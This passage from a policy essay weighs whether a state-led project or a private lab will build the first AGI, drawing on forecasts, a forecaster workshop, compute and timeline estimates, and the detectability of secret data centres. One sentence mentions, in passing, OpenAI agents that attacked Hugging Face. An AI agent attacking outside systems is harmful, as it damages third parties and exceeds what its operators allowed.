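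| Manifold | The US government owns or controls a major AI lab before 2029, according to reputable news outlets or an official announcement | September 2025 | 9 | 23% |
| Manifold | By 2030, the US or China puts at least $10 billion into a single AI project, or nationalises or merges labs on that scale | July 2025 | 7 | 77% |

There is no good public forecasting question on whether a government body will direct the training of the first AGI and control the resulting model. The 2021 Metaculus question comes closest, but "part of a government project" could also describe a company that trains the model under contract and keeps control of it. The takeover questions would resolve yes if a government took control of a minor AI company, or of a leading lab that had already built AGI. The $10 billion question is even looser, because a project on AI safety would satisfy it.

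Some of the probabilities are also little more than noise. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a nationalised organisation a 12% chance of developing the first AGI, up from the 10% they had given any government project two months earlier. A nationalised lab would presumably be a government project, so its probability should be the lower of the two. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed a 40% chance that some frontier company would be nationalised outright, but only two people had answered.

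### A workshop with a stricter definition

For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for three hours. The participants gave probabilities privately, read one another's reasons, looked at historical data, argued, and then answered again.

Their question was about an AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. This is narrower than AGI, though a system that powerful might soon lead to it. For the project to count as government-led, the government had to both decide when training started and stopped and acquire the finished model to use as it saw fit. Neither regulation nor taking over a finished model would count.

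The 34% is the average of the participants' answers. On average, they considered anything from 11% to 61% plausible. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The 34% breaks down into 14% for a government-led consortium of labs, 9% for a single contractor, 4% each for a government laboratory and a company nationalised midway, and 3% for a company working under legal compulsion. Even people who took a government project seriously thought the state would mostly rely on private labs.

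The historical data covered 35 American innovations, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted into five overlapping groups. The government had led 78% of megaprojects but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting the five groups equally produced a 59% chance of a government-led project, but the participants' final estimates were far lower. They were probably right, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 passed the dataset's megaproject threshold of 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion today, without a government leading it.

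Participants who expected the government to lead cited the military threat from China and the state's record with risky technology. Others thought AI might advance too quickly for officials to organise a project, particularly since a tenfold gain in research speed might not attract much attention. Participants' answers changed little after the discussion.

### How the date changes the odds

If AGI arrives before the end of 2028, those who already hold the chips, mostly American companies, have a large advantage. A government that started now would need legal authority, researchers and a site, and a data centre as large as the one in Abilene takes more than two years to complete. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a national project by 2028 therefore depends on the government using existing companies and their machines.

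If AGI arrives after about 2032, governments would have time for slower measures. Congress could fund a programme over several budgets, and utilities could finish large power stations. China might also have its own advanced chipmaking machines by then.

If AGI arrives later, governments would also have more time to take control of private labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Washington might do this in stages. Officials would first require labs to report on their models, then require permission for some training or releases, and later direct part of the labs' capacity towards classified work. Outright nationalisation would be a last resort after a crisis. The first stage has partly begun. Under a June 2026 executive order, labs can voluntarily show the government new models 30 days before release.

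The Cairo Review lists four developments that could speed up a government takeover: a model with dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the labs, and a Chinese breakthrough. Dangerous abilities have already appeared in Anthropic's Mythos and in the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but neither case led to a takeover, so one of these developments alone may not be enough.

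Metaculus forecasters expect later dates. In June 2026, their median for the first general AI system was February 2033, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2029 to June 2041. Extra years help companies as well as governments, since companies can build more data centres and earn more revenue, so a late date does not by itself make the 11% forecast for a government project look low. A late date helps governments most if private investment stalls or a crisis makes voters and legislators want government control.

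### How much computing AGI might need

An AGI training run might take about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what Grok 4's training used. At $2 an hour per H100, renting the chips would cost about $1.4 billion, which many companies and governments could pay. It might instead take 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would then require about 29 million H100-equivalents, which would cost almost $1 trillion at Colossus 2's prices.

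Epoch AI has estimated how many models will reach various levels of training compute, which gives a rough idea of how many developers could meet each requirement. Its middle projection has more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only 11 new models that year with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. One company may make several of those 11. Under Epoch's cautious assumptions, with only one or two developers still investing at the largest scale, the 11 falls to three.

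Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the gain run from about threefold to 60-fold a year because they measure different things. The threefold figure, close to the eight-month halving time that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, measures the fall in compute needed to train a language model to predict text with a given accuracy. The 60-fold figure compares the first model to reach a certain level of ability with later models that match it using less compute. It therefore includes gains from better training data and from anything the later developers learned by copying the first model.

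If AGI needed 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would reduce the requirement to the size of Grok 4's training run in about five and a half years, while a 60-fold gain would do so in about 18 months. The 60-fold rate applies to matching a model that already exists, so the lower estimates are a better guide to who builds the first AGI. The rate for new abilities could still be somewhat above threefold. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so an equal contribution from algorithms would also be about fivefold.

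More efficient methods also help the developer with the most compute. Suppose one lab has ten times as many chips as another and both use the same methods. An improvement that triples what the smaller lab can do also triples what the larger one can do, so the larger lab still reaches each level first. But better methods shorten the smaller lab's delay. If compute grows fivefold a year, the smaller lab needs about 17 months to reach the larger lab's present level, or about ten months if methods also improve threefold a year.

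The larger lab can also run more experiments, so it will probably find more improvements, and it can keep them secret for a while. The smaller lab gets ahead only if it discovers something important that the larger one missed.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. A government that downloads one can get a model nearly as good as the leader's, but it does not get the leader's newer methods or the chips to train a successor.

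### Several sites instead of one

A company that can split training across several sites does not need a single enormous site, which perhaps only a state could provide. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and periodically shares its updates to the model with the other sites.

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a model of about 3 terabytes and a data centre that can send roughly 100 gigabytes a second, so sending a full set of changes takes about 30 seconds. If the sites exchange changes every ten minutes and stop work while they wait, they lose about 5% of their time. Less frequent exchanges waste less time but can make the training less effective, because the copies of the model become more different from each other.

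Five or six sites the size of Colossus 2 could together use the 9 GW projected for the leading machine of 2030. Each would need its own grid connection or gas plant, but no single region would have to supply all the power. The developer would still need the same total number of chips and roughly the same amount of electricity. Splitting the work across sites would also help a government that wanted to pool several companies' data centres, because those data centres are already far apart.

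### Dean Ball's doubt about giant data centres

In November 2024 it was reasonable to ask whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion. Responding to the proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI, the AI policy writer Dean Ball (2024) predicted in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the next generation of large models would disappoint. He argued that larger training runs predictably make a model better at guessing the next word, but that each further improvement is smaller and costs far more. He doubted that these gains would justify the expense. With o1, OpenAI had also just shown another way to get better answers, which was to use more computing each time the model responds.

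Ball was partly right about training, since GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. But companies still built giant data centres because they also needed chips to run experiments and serve customers. Several companies could probably afford a $100 billion site, but none has finished one yet, and AGI may not need one.

### The four combinations

The table shows who would be favoured under each combination of date and compute. "Early" means before the end of 2028 and "late" means after about 2032. A small compute need is around 10²⁷ FLOP, and a large one is 10²⁹ or more.

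| | Small compute need | Large compute need |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | A leading private lab, probably American | The American lab or alliance of labs with the most chips |
| Late arrival | A private lab, possibly one that does not exist yet | A state-directed or state-run project, probably American |

If AGI comes early and takes little compute to build, the leading labs already have enough chips and lack only the right method. They run the most experiments and employ many of the best researchers, so one of them will probably find it first. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would also have a realistic chance. A state laboratory could afford the final training run but would have to find the method with fewer people and experiments.

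Very few projects could build AGI first if it comes early and needs a lot of compute. If the largest private training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass 10²⁹ FLOP around autumn 2028. The US government could reach that scale sooner only by pooling the companies' chips almost immediately. No order to do so is in sight, so the companies are favoured. China could not assemble enough chips by then even if it took every one in the country.

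If AGI arrives late and turns out to need little computing, developers will have had enough computing for years and been missing an idea. Almost anyone could have that idea, including a university group, a start-up or a public laboratory in a small country. Private labs would still be the best guess, because so many of the people looking for it work there. A state monopoly on the largest clusters would not stop other developers from getting there first.

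A state-run project has its best chance of being first if AGI arrives late and takes a lot of compute. On present trends private labs would pass 10²⁹ FLOP well before 2032, so this combination implies either that private investment has stalled or that AGI takes far more than 10²⁹ FLOP. In either case, a government can borrow to fund a project that investors won't, order companies to share chips, and wait many years for a return. The United States would start with more chips and closer ties to the leading labs. China would be a serious rival if it could make advanced chips in large numbers, because it has more spare electricity and could concentrate its resources more easily. In a 2024 interview that Ball quotes, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and fill it with a million Nvidia chips, though it has not tried anything on that scale.

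Of these four combinations, early arrival with a small compute requirement and late arrival with a large one are more likely than the other two. Rapid progress in methods would bring AGI sooner and also reduce the compute it needs, while a very large requirement would tend to delay it. The two likelier combinations favour opposite kinds of actor.

### Could a secret state project already be ahead?

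A secret project that was ahead because it had more chips would need something like another Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The computing hardware alone would cost almost $50 billion and draw 1.25 GW, and experiments would require more.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site that size needs rows of large cooling units. Analysts used satellite images of this equipment to dispute Elon Musk's claims about Colossus 2. A government could hide the chips underground, but it would still have to release the heat and bring in as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Grid operators and turbine suppliers would know about the demand. In *AI 2027*, diplomats considering an arms-control treaty rely on major data centres being hard to miss.

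Chip sales would provide another clue. The project would need about 600,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips while other buyers were waiting for theirs. Washington could order suppliers to keep quiet, but competitors would notice the missing deliveries. Beijing would have a harder time hiding its purchases, because Chinese companies are already short of chips.

A satellite image cannot show who is using a data centre or what they are training. A government could secretly rent part of a known site, or get early access to a private lab's unreleased model. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, then unavailable to the public, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A state may therefore be among the first users of AGI without a project of its own.

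A project would be much easier to hide if AGI needed little compute. About 54,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in nine months, using roughly 45 MW before cooling. Plenty of ordinary data centres are that large, and neither the power use nor the chip order would stand out. Outsiders cannot rule out such a project, but its researchers would have had to discover a method that the private labs missed, with far fewer chips for experiments.
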